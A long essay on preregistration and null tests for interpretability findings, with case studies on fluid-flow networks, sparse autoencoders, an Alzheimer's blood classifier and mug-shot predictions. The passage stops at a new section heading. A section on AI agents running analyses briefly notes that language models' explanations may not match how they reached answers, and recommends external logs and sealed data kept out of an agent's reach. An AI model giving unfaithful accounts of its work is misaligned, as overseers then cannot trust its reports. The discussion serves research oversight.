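Choosing a test after looking at the data raises the risk of a false positive, even if the researcher runs only that test. She might plot a feature in each of 12 layers, pick the layer where it separates the groups best, and test only that layer on the same data. If the layers were independent, a feature unrelated to the groups would pass at the 5% level 46% of the time (1 − 0.95¹²), although she ran and reported only one test. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the true figure is lower, but a reader can't work it out from the published result.

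The choice of analysis can also change the conclusion. Hofman and colleagues give an example from their earlier work on predicting how often people repost something on social media. A model that predicted whether a post would get at least 10 reposts was right almost 100% of the time, largely because very few posts get that many. When the task was to predict the number of reposts, a model using the same data explained about 35% of the variation.

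### Structure in networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found "active" regions, because they deliberately left out the correction for testing thousands of places at once. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the exercise with BERT, a language network, after replacing all its weights with random numbers. The researchers fed it 300 film reviews. Several directions in its activity correlated with whether a review was positive, and a probe could predict this better than chance.

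A correction for multiple tests would remove most of the correlations. The probe is harder to dismiss, because even a random network turns different words into different numbers. Its activity therefore carries real information about which words a review contains, even though the network did not learn that information, and a probe can use it to learn that "terrible" suggests a negative review.

The proposed remedy is to run the same analysis on many randomised copies of the network. If *B* is the number of copies,

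*p* = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well as the real network) / (*B* + 1)

With 100 copies, 7 of which do as well, *p* is 8/101, or about 0.08. The researchers tried this on three probing tasks with 100 copies each:

| Task | Against guessing | Against randomised copies |
|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative review (BERT) | Every layer far better | No layer distinguishable |
| Part of speech (BERT) | Better, especially in the middle layers | Only the middle layers better, by much less |
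| Latitude and longitude of named places (Pythia-160m) | Far better even before the first layer | Final layers better |

In the third task, the copies had the trained word representations but randomised later layers. The word representations alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, so most of the apparent map was present before any further processing.

These tests concern what training added to the network. An analyst with a claim about nature needs a different test, because her claim can be true even if a random network led her to it. For example, a set of words she finds using a random network may really mark positive reviews. To test for a link with the world, she can shuffle the outcomes, so that each patient gets another patient's diagnosis, then rerun the analysis and apply the same formula. If some cases are related, she has to shuffle in a way that accounts for this.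 *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists shuffled labels among its possible tests. They take little extra computation because the analyst can reuse activity she has already recorded.

Shuffling can also deal with forking paths, provided the researcher repeats the whole search on each shuffle. Correcting for 2,160 separate analyses would require a p-value of at most about 0.000023, which takes at least 43,199 shuffles. If she instead compares the best of the 2,160 real results with the best of the 2,160 from each shuffle, 20 shuffles are enough to get a p-value below 0.05. But a program has to make all the choices, because she can't take a choice she made by eye and repeat it on shuffled data she has never seen.

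Several incompatible explanations can fit a network equally well, for instance when two parts of it each suffice to produce the same output. Neither kind of null test solves this problem, because beating a random network doesn't show which explanation is right. The researchers also exempt exploratory work from their framework, since its purpose is to generate hypotheses. That seems right to me only if somebody later marks where exploration ended, which can be done in a preregistration.

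### Registration and registered reports

To preregister a study, a researcher enters the hypothesis, design and analysis plan on a site such as the Open Science Framework or AsPredicted, which dates the entry. She can keep it private until she publishes. On AsPredicted's form, she states whether any data exist yet, what the hypothesis is, how she will measure the main outcome, which analyses she will run, which cases she will exclude, and how many she will collect. Setting that number in advance keeps her from continuing to collect data until the result looks good. Medical registries began in the 1960s as a way to recruit patients. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux, 2023) traces preregistration in the modern sense to a parapsychology journal in the 1970s.

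An ordinary preregistration doesn't require review, but registered reports are reviewed in two stages. In the first, the authors submit the introduction, methods and analysis plan before collecting data. If the reviewers think the question is worthwhile and the plan can answer it, the journal commits to publishing the paper whatever the result. In the second, the authors add the results, and the reviewers check that they followed the plan. *Practical routes to preregistration* explains that only minor changes are allowed after the first stage, with the editor's approval, though authors may add exploratory analyses. The journal *Cortex* introduced the format in 2013, and more than 300 journals now offer it.

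The commitment to publish matters because a registered study can still go unpublished. *Implementing open science and reproducible research practices in mental health research* cites a finding that 98% of positive antidepressant trials were published, compared with 48% of negative ones.

### What happened in other sciences

In *An Excess of Positive Results* (2021), Scheel and colleagues compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers that tested a hypothesis. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports. The 96% is hard to believe, because even if every hypothesis were true, studies with an 80% chance of detecting the effect would support only 80% of them. Scheel and colleagues think it plausible that the gap arose because registered reports reduce publication bias, false positives, or both. But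 researchers chose the format themselves and may prefer it for hypotheses they think are unlikely to be supported, so the gap probably overstates the format's effect.

In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. All of the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, were in the public registry ClinicalTrials.gov before publication.

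Because registration and date coincide perfectly, anything else that changed around 2000 could explain the drop. Kaplan and Irvin ruled out some alternatives. The later trials used a placebo about as often as the earlier ones (64%, compared with 60%), so tougher comparisons are not the reason. Their best evidence is that 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other heart-related outcome, so almost half might have reported a success if they had been free to choose their main outcome. However, their list shows that 18 of the 25 had received funding before 2000, so many of these trials were probably registered before the results but well after the trial had begun.

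Registration without review has a weaker record, and comparisons within psychology give conflicting results on whether it lowers the rate of positive results. In sports science, *The Uptake of Preregistration* (Bennett, Blake and colleagues, 2026) found full support for the hypothesis in 61 of 134 preregistered studies (46%) and 608 of 1,072 others (57%). In 93 of the 134 preregistered studies, the registered plan contained no hypothesis or a different one from the paper.

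### Explore, freeze, confirm

Gelman and Loken doubted that they could preregister most of their own work, because they had learned so much by looking at the data. Where new data are easy to get, they recommended two studies, one exploratory and one with a fixed plan. In their example, Brian Nosek, Jeffrey Spies and Matt Motyl found a large effect of political attitudes on perception, then repeated the study before publishing. The new sample should have given them over a 99% chance of detecting the effect, but the result was not significant (*p* = 0.59).

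Readouts suit this pattern well. The analyst whose rule about heat-stabilising positions failed on 100 proteins can now treat those proteins as exploratory data and run any analysis she likes on them, including all 2,160. If she ends up with a revised rule that excludes positions near the end of the chain, she freezes five things before anyone measures another protein.

| What she freezes | In this example |
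|---|---|
| Feature | The exact model and autoencoder files, the layer, and the feature's number in the list |
| Label | The full wording of the rule for marking a position, with its exception |
| Variable | The fall in melting temperature at the marked position minus the fall at its unmarked partner |
| Code | The scripts that mark the positions and turn the instrument's readings into one average |
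| Pass rule | An average difference of 2 to 6 °C over a stated number of new proteins |

She chose the revised rule partly for its large effect in the exploratory data, so the true effect is probably smaller, and the test may need more proteins than the exploratory effect suggests. With the spread of 5 °C assumed earlier, a rule with a true difference of 2.5 °C would pass 84% of the time with 100 proteins and 98% with 400.

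Things will go wrong in the laboratory, so she also writes branching rules, which say in advance what she will do in each foreseeable case. She keeps her earlier rule for proteins that will not fold and adds two more:

- If the known mutations fail their check, she repeats the run once. If they fail again, she reports no result.
- If a sample is lost, she takes the next protein on a reserve list whose order she has already fixed.

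A colleague who does not know which copy was altered at the marked position should decide whether a sample counts as lost. Otherwise, researchers may mistake a reading that contradicts their hypothesis for a faulty one.

Then she opens the sealed results once and runs the frozen code. If she needs to change the plan, she should date every amendment and give the reason. The test remains confirmatory if she makes the change before the results are available. An analysis changed later is exploratory, even if the change is sensible, and she reports the original analysis beside it.

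The plan's date has to come from a source the researcher doesn't control. Hofman and colleagues suggest saving the plan in the project's code repository, which is convenient, but people can set the dates there to whatever they like, so a registry is safer. If she wants to keep the plan secret, she can publish a cryptographic hash of it, a short string calculated from the file that changes completely if she alters a single character. Anyone can later check that the plan she reveals matches the string.

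### Existing templates

Researchers in machine learning have adapted the forms from psychology in different ways.

van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021), in *Preregistering NLP research*, wrote separate lists of questions for different kinds of paper on language technology. The list for an experiment asks how familiar the researchers are with the data, and how far other people's work on the same data has shaped their hypotheses. The list for reproducing an earlier result asks what would count as failure and what margin of error is acceptable. Since most of the field reuses public datasets, van Miltenburg and colleagues say it is usually fine to register after the data exist, as long as the model's outputs do not. That works for a claim about a model. For a readout, the outputs are the exploratory material, and it is the measurements of the world that must not exist yet, or must at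 least be out of reach.

Hofman and colleagues use two forms for preregistration. The first, filled in before training, covers the question, the outcome, the data, the metrics and the baselines. The second, filled in before testing, records the finished model, any earlier access to the test data, and any changes of plan. They tried the procedure with six PhD students, who had 90 minutes to predict depression in teenagers from survey answers. Several had to be reminded to write down a decision and not a list of options. One decided during training that another way to fill in missing values was better, but kept to the registered method. Five of the six saw value in the procedure. But when the students were asked what they would do about a disappointing test score, three described going back to the test data, which suggests that filling in a form isn't enough to teach people why they shouldn't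 do this.

The 2020 and 2021 workshops at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, were closer to registered reports, because reviewers accepted proposals before the authors ran the experiments. In 2023, Søgaard and colleagues saw little sign that such workshops had changed ordinary practice.

| | Van Miltenburg and colleagues | Hofman and colleagues | NeurIPS workshops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Questions for each type of paper | One form before training, one before testing | A reviewed proposal |
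| Outside review | Optional | None | Required |
| Most useful for readouts | Questions about familiarity with the data and about failure | The second date, after exploration | Criticism while the plan can still change |

The two-step form fits best, with the analyst completing the second step when she freezes the readout. None of the templates covers how she chose the feature, who or what wrote the label, or how a random network or a shuffled outcome scored, so she would have to add those questions.

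Bell and Kampman (2021), in *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis*, suggest registering the range of settings to search, or the method of searching, when nobody can predict the best setting. They also recommend a multiverse analysis, which reports the result of every reasonable choice. If a claim holds in 1,900 of 2,160 analyses, for example, it does not depend on a lucky threshold. But all the analyses use the same cases, so a chance pattern in those cases could appear in every one.

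### When an AI agent runs the analyses

An AI agent can run all 2,160 analyses and then think of more, which makes the search larger but also easier to examine. Gelman and Loken's difficulty was that nobody knows what a researcher would have done with different data, but an analyst can test what an agent would have done. She gives it copies of the exploratory data with the outcomes shuffled, along with the same instructions and budget, and counts how often it returns a finding at least as strong as the real one. If 4 of 99 shuffled runs do, *p* is 5/100. This *p*-value accounts for the analyses the agent ran as well as those it would have run on different data.

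The calculation is valid only if the runs are alike. The agent must be the same version in each run and must not remember the real result, and the analyst must not have rewritten its instructions after seeing what it found. Rewriting them is also an analysis choice that depends on the data, and the agent's log will not record it. The registration should therefore include the agent's version, instructions, tools, budget and stopping rule.

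One of the students in Hofman and colleagues' trial proposed logging and timestamping every action during data preparation and training. This is practical when an AI agent does the work, but software outside the agent should keep the log. The log should include abandoned sessions, because a complete record of one session doesn't show how many others were run. The logged actions are better evidence than the agent's account of its reasons. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites several studies in which language models' explanations did not match how they had reached their answers.

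The sealed data should be stored where the agent cannot read it. Withholding the password protects the data better than telling the agent not to look. An agent could also easily file a hundred registrations, and its owner could then publish only those that pass, so readers need to see every registration from the project.

### Objections

Søgaard and colleagues present the case against preregistration as a dialogue between two invented philosophers, in which the sceptic objects that people can register a hypothesis after they know the result. In his example, Hippocrates examines ten soldiers with brain injuries, drops the hypothesis that does badly, and registers the one that does well. More subtly, a researcher can find an old hypothesis in the literature that happens to match the new result and present it as the starting point. No registry can prevent this when the researcher already has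 the data, and Gelman and Loken thought it close to meaningless to register analyses of familiar public data. Researchers can avoid the problem by registering the plan before the measurements exist, or by having somebody else hold the outcomes until the plan is public. An analyst who can do neither should call the result exploratory.

The sceptic also worries that registration will become a badge of honour and push students towards safe, predictable studies. He cites work on a multilingual version of BERT whose most interesting findings nobody could have listed beforehand. Discouraging such work would seriously harm interpretability, where most of the value so far has come from surprises. But under the scheme above, researchers don't have to register the exploration, and they record the surprising finding when it ends. Søgaard and colleagues would require registration only for confirmatory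 work in which a false positive could do real harm. By that standard, a study to confirm a blood test read out of a network should need registration, but one to confirm a curious finding about chess probably should not.

The objection with the most evidence behind it is that plans are vague, as the sports studies show. Writing the plan as code helps, because a script either produces a verdict or doesn't. The analyst can also test her plan by giving it to two colleagues with made-up results. If they disagree about whether the hypothesis passed, the plan is still too vague.

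Aba Szollosi and colleagues argued in 2020 that preregistration may make research more transparent without improving its reasoning or theories. They are right, and this is a real concern for readouts, which often come with no theory. Registering a lenient prediction does not make the test more severe, though a registered report at least lets reviewers object before anyone spends money on the experiment.

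In 2023 John Protzko and colleagues, among them some of the best-known advocates of preregistration, reported in *Nature Human Behaviour* that new findings in social science replicated very well when laboratories used rigorous methods, including preregistration. The journal retracted the paper in 2024, partly because the team had not preregistered the measures and analyses behind the main claim, although the paper said they had. Critics found the problem by comparing the paper with the project's public records. The case shows that experienced people can misdescribe their own plans and that reviewers can miss it. It isn't evidence that preregistration fails, because the main claim had not been preregistered.

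## What have preregistered interpretability studies found?

Interpretability researchers first tried informal versions of preregistration. A researcher who posts as TurnTrout led a team studying a network that steers a mouse through mazes towards cheese. Team members individually wrote down predictions as they worked, and readers could add their own before seeing the results. One prediction was the probability that a probe halfway through the network would locate the cheese with over 70% accuracy. In 2026 several researchers went further and decided what would count as a pass before they saw their results.

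### Fluid flow

The most thorough example is the work of one person with one consumer graphics card. Modgil (2026), in *Readable Is Not Steerable*, tested whether networks trained on fluid flow organise their internal activity around physical quantities. The data were simulations of a swirling two-dimensional fluid that gradually slows down, so Modgil could calculate every quantity exactly. Modgil distinguishes three properties that people often run together:

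- A quantity is *decodable* if a probe can read it from the activity.
- It is *prominent* if it dominates the directions that stand out without any labels. Here these are the directions that change most slowly as the flow evolves.
- It is *steerable* if pushing the activity along some direction changes that quantity in the network's output without spoiling the rest.

In the first study, the main network learned to predict its own internal description of a later frame. Modgil compared it with an untrained copy, a copy trained on made-up dynamics that break the laws of physics, and a network that saw only single frames. To pass, the main network had to beat the untrained copy by a set margin on at least three of five quantities, including the share of the area dominated by rotation. That quantity was required so that the network could not pass just by registering how strong the flow was. Further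 criteria covered viscosity and the prominence of enstrophy, which measures the total strength of the swirling. The table gives the share of variation that a probe explained.

| Quantity | Untrained | Real flow | Made-up dynamics | Single frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enstrophy | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Number of vortices | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Area dominated by rotation | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
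| Viscosity | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.70 |

The main network failed all three criteria, and the verdict was "not supported". The network trained on false physics scored higher than the main network's 0.93 for enstrophy, so that score is not good evidence that the main network had learned some physics. The made-up flows changed more slowly, which made them easier to predict. Dropping the clause about rotation afterwards would have raised the verdict to "partially supported", but the relaxed rule would also have passed the network trained on false physics.

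The second study followed up an unplanned result in the first, where enstrophy was prominent in a network that drew the future flow directly. After exploring this on new data, Modgil registered two main hypotheses. One was that drawing the flow makes enstrophy prominent, even when the network draws only the present frame. The other was that a common training penalty, which discourages the network's internal numbers from repeating one another, lowers enstrophy's prominence by at least 0.20.

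The first hypothesis held on newly trained networks and 1,005 unseen simulations. Prominence was 0.86 for networks that drew velocity and 0.80 for those that drew local rotation, compared with 0.38 for untrained networks. The penalty lowered prominence by 0.34 in the velocity networks and 0.15 in the rotation networks, so the second hypothesis failed for one of the two types and the verdict was "partially supported". The networks from the exploratory stage would have passed on the same sealed data, with a drop of 0.26. Testing only those networks on new data would therefore not have revealed the problem, which was variation between training runs.

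The penalty also made enstrophy easier to decode but less prominent. However, it made the drawings about 25 times less accurate, which may partly explain the drop in prominence.

### Why a readable quantity may not be steerable

Before the third study, Modgil tried pushing the activity of 21 existing networks along 84 directions, and none noticeably changed the output. Another direction, fitted using labels, tracked the division of energy between large and small swirls with a correlation of at least 0.97, but pushing along it barely changed the output either.

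A simple case shows how this can happen. Suppose two internal numbers, *a* and *b*, both equal the quantity on every real input. A probe that reads *a* is always right, but the part of the network that draws the picture uses only *b*. Pushing *a* up by one raises the probe's reading by one and leaves the picture unchanged. More generally, a small push of size *ε* along a direction *d* has two effects:

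change in the probe's reading = *ε* (*w* · *d*)

change in the output ≈ *ε* *J* *d*

where *w* holds the probe's weights and *J* describes how sensitive the output is to each internal number. Fitting the probe determines *w* without using *J*, so a perfect probe guarantees nothing about the second line.

Modgil then designed networks to have controls, or "dials". The drawing part could get the flow's overall strength only from a code of eight numbers, and its other input carried a degraded copy of the division of energy between large and small swirls. The preregistration required a working dial for both quantities in at least four of five new networks. All five had one for strength, but only three had one for the division of energy, so the verdict was again "partially supported". Neither of the two comparison designs produced a dial for the division of energy.

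Three successes in five networks are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 15% to 95%. A second rule for finding the dials also worked in three of the five networks, and at least one of the two rules worked in every network. Modgil reported this combined result but did not count it, because using both rules gives every network two chances.

### Sealing the test data

In the first study, only the written protocol kept Modgil from opening the test set twice. In the later studies, the data-loading program opened a sealed set only if the unmodified preregistration was in the repository and the frozen evaluation script called the program. Modgil also recorded a cryptographic hash of each trained network beforehand. One network in the third study passed after a cleaning step that might have helped it. Modgil chose not to rerun it on the sealed data without that step, because that would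 have required opening the set again.

*When Does Correction Become Repair?* (2026) studied interventions inside language models that use tools. It used a program to check the software versions, settings and hashes without opening the evaluation data. It also discloses that the researchers chose the type and strength of intervention on development data. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) has a table giving the status of each analysis, with a useful middle category for analyses that the researchers came up with late but decided how to interpret before seeing the results.

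These locks protect against carelessness more than deceit, because whoever writes a lock can also remove it. Modgil, for example, could have regenerated the sealed simulations from their settings at any time.

### When does a transformer encode the state of its world?

Transformers, the networks behind modern language models, can learn more than their training sequences seem to contain. For example, probes can recover the position of the pieces from a transformer trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. In a small study from June 2026, a researcher proposed that a network encodes a feature if, and only if, it needs the feature to predict the next item. The researcher committed two sets of predictions to a public repository before generating or downloading the data. A feature would count as absent if a probe scored at most 0.10 higher on the trained network than on an untrained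 one.

The first test used paths through 100,000 small mazes. Choosing the next step requires the current cell and the goal but not the starting cell, so the network should not have encoded the starting cell late in the path. But a probe for the starting cell scored 0.20 on the trained network and 0.05 on the untrained one. The network also failed to encode a distance that the rule predicted it would.

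The researcher then added a second mechanism, "carry-through", in which the network copies items from its input forward whether or not it needs them. The next test used logs of requests to a NASA web server in 1995. Carry-through implied that the network would retain the size of the first request in a session, and it did, with a gap of +0.17. The running count of large responses should have been absent, because the network would have to compute it and did not need it, but the gap was +0.29. The count tends to rise during a session, so the researcher checked whether the probe was only detecting position, and the gap was still +0.22.

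Carry-through was the only hypothesis left. The researcher says it has passed both of its tests, but one of them is the maze result that inspired it, so I would count only one. The researcher gave it about a 40% chance of surviving the next determined attempt to refute it.

### Gemma, HiPACE and "Natural Ungrokking"

*Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (Richards, 2026) tested a prediction about the geometry of meaning in Gemma 2 2B, a small open language model from Google. Holonomy is the rotation of an arrow after it is carried around a loop on a curved surface, such as a globe, without being turned along the way; on a flat sheet, the arrow comes back pointing the same way. Richards divided this rotation by the loop's area and predicted that the result would be at least 25% higher on planes defined by two active features than on planes defined by one active and one inactive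 feature. Across 390 text passages, it was about 26% lower (95% interval: 14% to 36% lower).

The reversal does not show that meaning flattens the geometry. The active pairs were also the most strongly active ones available, and in a later check, distortion in the measurement accounted for about 40% of the variation in the difference. Under the registered rule, the hypothesis counts as falsified whenever the whole interval lies below the 25% threshold, so a precisely measured effect of zero would also have falsified it.

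Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, studied why a sparse autoencoder sometimes merges related concepts, such as apple and banana, into one shared "fruit" feature. Suppose *k* related concepts are present, each made up of a shared part and its own part of size *α*, and each active feature costs *λ*. Separate features cost *λk*. The shared feature alone costs *λ* plus an error of *α*²*k*, so it is cheaper when

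*λ* ≥ *α*²*k* / (*k* − 1)

The researchers expected a higher threshold to mean less merging, so they predicted a correlation of −0.6 or lower between the threshold and their measure of merging across 50 families of words in the language model Pythia-160m. The correlation was +0.41. They had measured merging as the share of a family's words with the same strongest feature, which is higher by chance in small families. They developed a new measure on those families, froze it, and tested it on unseen families, where the correlations were −0.61 and −0.91 in two layers.

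That is a legitimate way to recover from a failed test, but it did give the theory a second chance to pass, with a slightly different measure for each layer. The researchers report the original failure in the main text but not in the abstract.

The formula had also worked in all 30 simulated settings built to satisfy its assumptions. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) reported a similar result for a theory of when networks develop similar representations. Preregistered tests confirmed the theory's main predictions in simple mathematical models but contradicted several of them in trained networks that did not meet its assumptions.

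In *Natural Ungrokking*, Li and Sreedhar (2026) trained a language model with 11.5 million weights. It learned to continue "Sue cried because" with "she" but later lost the rule, although the training text still contained examples of it. They published a ledger of every registered prediction: 22 passed, 12 failed, and 8 could not be scored because a measurement or intervention had failed its own checks. Predictions about destroying the rule by editing the training text mostly passed, but adding supporting examples never restored the rule, contrary to their predictions. Their main "mechanism" measure compares the probabilities of "she" and "he", so much of the ledger concerns the network's output rather than its internal activity. They have also registered predictions about 18 more training runs that they have completed but not examined.

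### How much weight can the results bear?

| Study | Network | Registered predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Modgil | Small image networks | One hypothesis not supported, two partially supported |
| Study of world states | 0.27 to 13 million weights | One passed, three failed |
| Richards | About 2 billion weights | Two failed, one untestable |
| Zhang and colleagues | 160 million weights | Original measure failed, replacement passed |
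| Li and Sreedhar | 11.5 million weights | 22 passed, 12 failed, 8 unscoreable |

In four of the five, the main registered hypothesis failed or held only in part. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026), on failures in merged models, had similarly mixed results, with 7 of its 14 original predictions holding, 4 failing and 3 split. Predictions could fail under these pass rules, but the results don't give a failure rate for the field. Researchers may be more likely to publicise a registration when the failure is itself the main result, and nobody knows how many registered plans stayed in private repositories. Some predictions were also less risky than others. For example, one of Li and Sreedhar's 22 passes was that a trace of supporting text would not restore the rule, but even larger amounts did not restore it.

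Researchers keep most of these records themselves. *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026), a study of groups of language models, describes its dated files as "local records, not a third-party registry". A hash alone does not prove a file's date. Richards deposited the experiment in Zenodo, an outside archive, but the deposit includes the measurements, so its date cannot show that the plan came first. Experiments that need little computing are also easy to run privately before registering anything. Zhang and colleagues, for example, used less than two hours on one graphics processor.

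I would still trust the failures, since someone faking a record would presumably have faked a success. The passes need more support, but outsiders can train new networks and repeat the test, which takes few resources.

Outside reviewers could also have improved the plans. They might have noticed that small families would distort the HiPACE measure, or asked Richards for a control with two active features. Modgil's study, Richards's study and the world-state study each had a single author who had a lot of help from AI. Modgil's coding agent drafted the preregistrations, ran the experiments and kept the log. Modgil suggests a registered report for one of the next tests.

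Nearly all these predictions are about networks rather than nature. Enstrophy was already well understood, so Modgil would have learned nothing new about fluids even if every test had passed. Shifting a network's activations along an internal direction tests only a claim about the network, as does swapping the markers on the COVID-19 X-rays.

Modgil's sealed data also came from the same simulator as the training data, so a new pattern found in both might belong only to the simulator. This risk is real because a version of the simulator with the wrong sign in one term still passed the checks on energy conservation and known solutions. Modgil had to add three more tests to catch the error. If a network suggested an unknown relation between two properties of a flow, a researcher could register it in the same way, but the sealed data would have to be measurements of a real fluid.

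## What happened when readouts were tested on new patients, records and players?

Four studies tested readouts on patients' blood, judges' decisions, photographs of eyes and chess grandmasters' play. Each started with a network that could do something people could not do or could not explain. The researchers turned what they saw in the network into a claim and tested it on held-out cases, though some were much more careful than others to keep those cases separate.

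### Alzheimer's disease and the length of DNA fragments

Dying cells release short pieces of DNA into the blood. The company Prima Mente trained Pleiades, a network with 7 billion weights, on fragments like these and on DNA from cells. The data included methylation, chemical tags on DNA that help control which genes are active. Prima Mente then trained a classifier to detect Alzheimer's disease from Pleiades' internal activity, using blood from 81 people in an Oxford University study, about half of whom had the disease.

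*Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes how Goodfire, an interpretability company, investigated what the classifier relied on. The team expected it to rely mostly on methylation, which earlier research had linked to Alzheimer's. Using probes, they could decode both methylation and fragment length from the last layer, but this didn't show which one the classifier used. The team then trained a sparse autoencoder on that layer and used attribution to find the features that contributed most to the classifier's predictions. Nine features accounted for most of its performance, and all nine were strongly correlated with fragment length. Cancer researchers already use fragment length for early detection, but according to Goodfire, nobody had systematically applied it to Alzheimer's.

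The hypothesis was therefore that fragment lengths differ between people with and without the disease. To test it without the network, the team calculated seven statistics, such as the average length and the share of very short fragments, in each of 354 regions of the genome. That gave 2,478 candidate variables, or about 31 per person in the training group. The team drew 100 random resamples of this group and kept the eleven variables that its selection procedure chose in at least 90 of them. It then used these variables in a logistic regression.

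The team tested the classifier on 25 people from another cohort, OPTIMA, and measured its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy person. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. If, for example, 12 of the 25 had the disease, there would be 12 × 13 = 156 pairs of one patient and one healthy person, and an AUROC of 0.78 would mean that the classifier ranked about 122 of them correctly.

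| What the classifier used | AUROC on the 25 people | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Estimated cell types the DNA came from | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

Fragment length did better than chance, but its lead over methylation is less certain. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the difference of 0.23 has a 95% interval of roughly −0.09 to 0.55.

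The study's best safeguard was that the team chose the 11 variables using only the training group and put the rival kinds of measurement through the same selection. But the article mentions no dated plan, no rule for what would count as a pass, and no main comparison named beforehand. The team scored six combinations of measurements on the same 25 people and called the combination of all three, which had the joint highest score, the final classifier. The 0.78 for fragment length alone is therefore more trustworthy than the 0.84 for the combination, because the readout had suggested fragment length alone. The article also introduces the OPTIMA group as the test set for the original Pleiades classifier. If Prima Mente had already scored that classifier on these people, its success there may have been part of the reason for looking inside it.

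The team also tried the final classifier on people with Parkinson's disease, and it scored 0.51 (0.41 to 0.62). Goodfire takes this to mean that the signal may be specific to Alzheimer's. However, a classifier that failed on that dataset for technical reasons would also score about 0.5. Including some Alzheimer's patients in the same dataset would have distinguished the two explanations.

Fragment length could also reflect how laboratories handle blood. For example, white blood cells that burst while a sample waits to be processed release long pieces of DNA. The team partly guarded against this by ranking the regions within each person, because anything that lengthened all of a person's fragments equally would not change the ranks. Handling that affected some regions more than others could still mislead the classifier. The OPTIMA samples differed from the training samples in age, method of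 diagnosis and possibly processing, so the same handling effect is less likely to have misled the classifier in both sets, although OPTIMA is also an Oxford project.

Goodfire said that validation in larger cohorts was under way. GEN, a biotechnology news outlet, reports that Pleiades is in use in SANDBOX, a clinical study at 15 British sites. According to GEN, the network has an 89% success rate in detecting early Alzheimer's and Parkinson's, or 97% when combined with protein markers. These figures describe the whole network, which could be this accurate even if it relied on something other than fragment length. A direct test of the readout would apply the 11 variables, with their weights unchanged, to new patients.

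### Judges and mug shots

Soon after an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial in jail or at home. By law, the decision should depend on the risk that the defendant will flee or reoffend. *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation* (Ludwig and Mullainathan, 2024) trained a network to predict these decisions from the defendant's mug shot alone, using arrests from Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, where judges jailed about 23% of defendants.

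The network's AUROC was only 0.625, but judges' decisions are hard to predict from anything, and the face accounted for between a quarter and nearly half of the predictable variation. Age, sex, race, skin colour and the facial traits that psychologists had already studied, such as apparent trustworthiness, did not explain much of the face's contribution. The guesses of people paid to predict which defendants the judge would jail did not explain much of it either, so the network had apparently picked up something else about faces.

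Ludwig and Mullainathan used a second network, which generates realistic faces, to find out what in a mug shot affected the predicted chance of jail. They used it to alter a synthetic mug shot so that the prediction rose or fell as much as possible. The resulting pairs of faces differed mainly in what moved the prediction, while two real faces would also differ in many irrelevant ways. This is a borderline kind of readout because nobody examined particular units or features inside the predictive network.

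The researchers had other people name the difference, because they thought a creative researcher might see almost anything in the altered faces, as in an ink blot. They showed the pairs to people recruited online and paid them for guessing which face the network rated as more likely to be jailed. With feedback, these participants improved from slightly above chance to nearly 70% correct. They then described the difference, and many independently said that one face looked tidier or better groomed. A separate group rated real mug shots for grooming, and the ratings correlated with the network's predictions. The researchers repeated the procedure with pairs of equally well-groomed faces, and this time participants described one face as fuller and heavier.

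These descriptions led to the hypotheses that judges are more likely to release well-groomed defendants and more likely to release heavy-faced ones. Detention rates differed by 5.5 percentage points between the top and bottom quarters of the grooming ratings, and by 7 points between the top and bottom quarters of the heaviness ratings. For comparison, the rates differed by 4.8 points between people arrested for violent and non-violent crimes. Staff at a public defender's office and a legal aid society had not known of either pattern.

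Those results came from 9,604 cases that the networks had not trained on. But Ludwig and Mullainathan had run many models on those cases while writing the article, and they worried that their own choices could cause overfitting. They had therefore locked away another 19,009 cases until the journal accepted the article. The locked set contained people who appeared nowhere in the other data, as well as all the usable cases from the final six months. Judges jailed only 15% of defendants in those months, so the locked data also tested the claims under somewhat different conditions. They then reran their main analyses on the locked set and reported that the core findings, including those on the two facial features, were "qualitatively similar".

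This is strong protection against forking paths, because the analyses were already in the accepted article. Unlike with a registered report, however, the journal had seen favourable results before accepting the article. "Qualitatively similar" is also a loose standard. If the difference for grooming had shrunk from 5.5 points to 3, readers could reasonably disagree about whether the claim had met that standard.

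The locked cases came from the same county and the same sheriff's cameras, so they provide little evidence about judges elsewhere. They also can't show that grooming influences judges, because a dishevelled defendant may behave differently in court and the judge may react to the behaviour. Ludwig and Mullainathan found that the two features did not seem to be mere proxies for drug use, mental illness or poverty, then ran an experiment. Participants playing the role of judge saw criminal records alongside mug shots that the researchers had randomly altered to look more or less groomed, or more or less heavy-faced. They were more likely to jail defendants who looked less groomed or less heavy-faced. Because the alterations were random, the faces must have caused the difference, but the participants were not judges and their decisions were hypothetical. The researchers leave open whether the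 two features influence real judges.

### Sex differences in the retina

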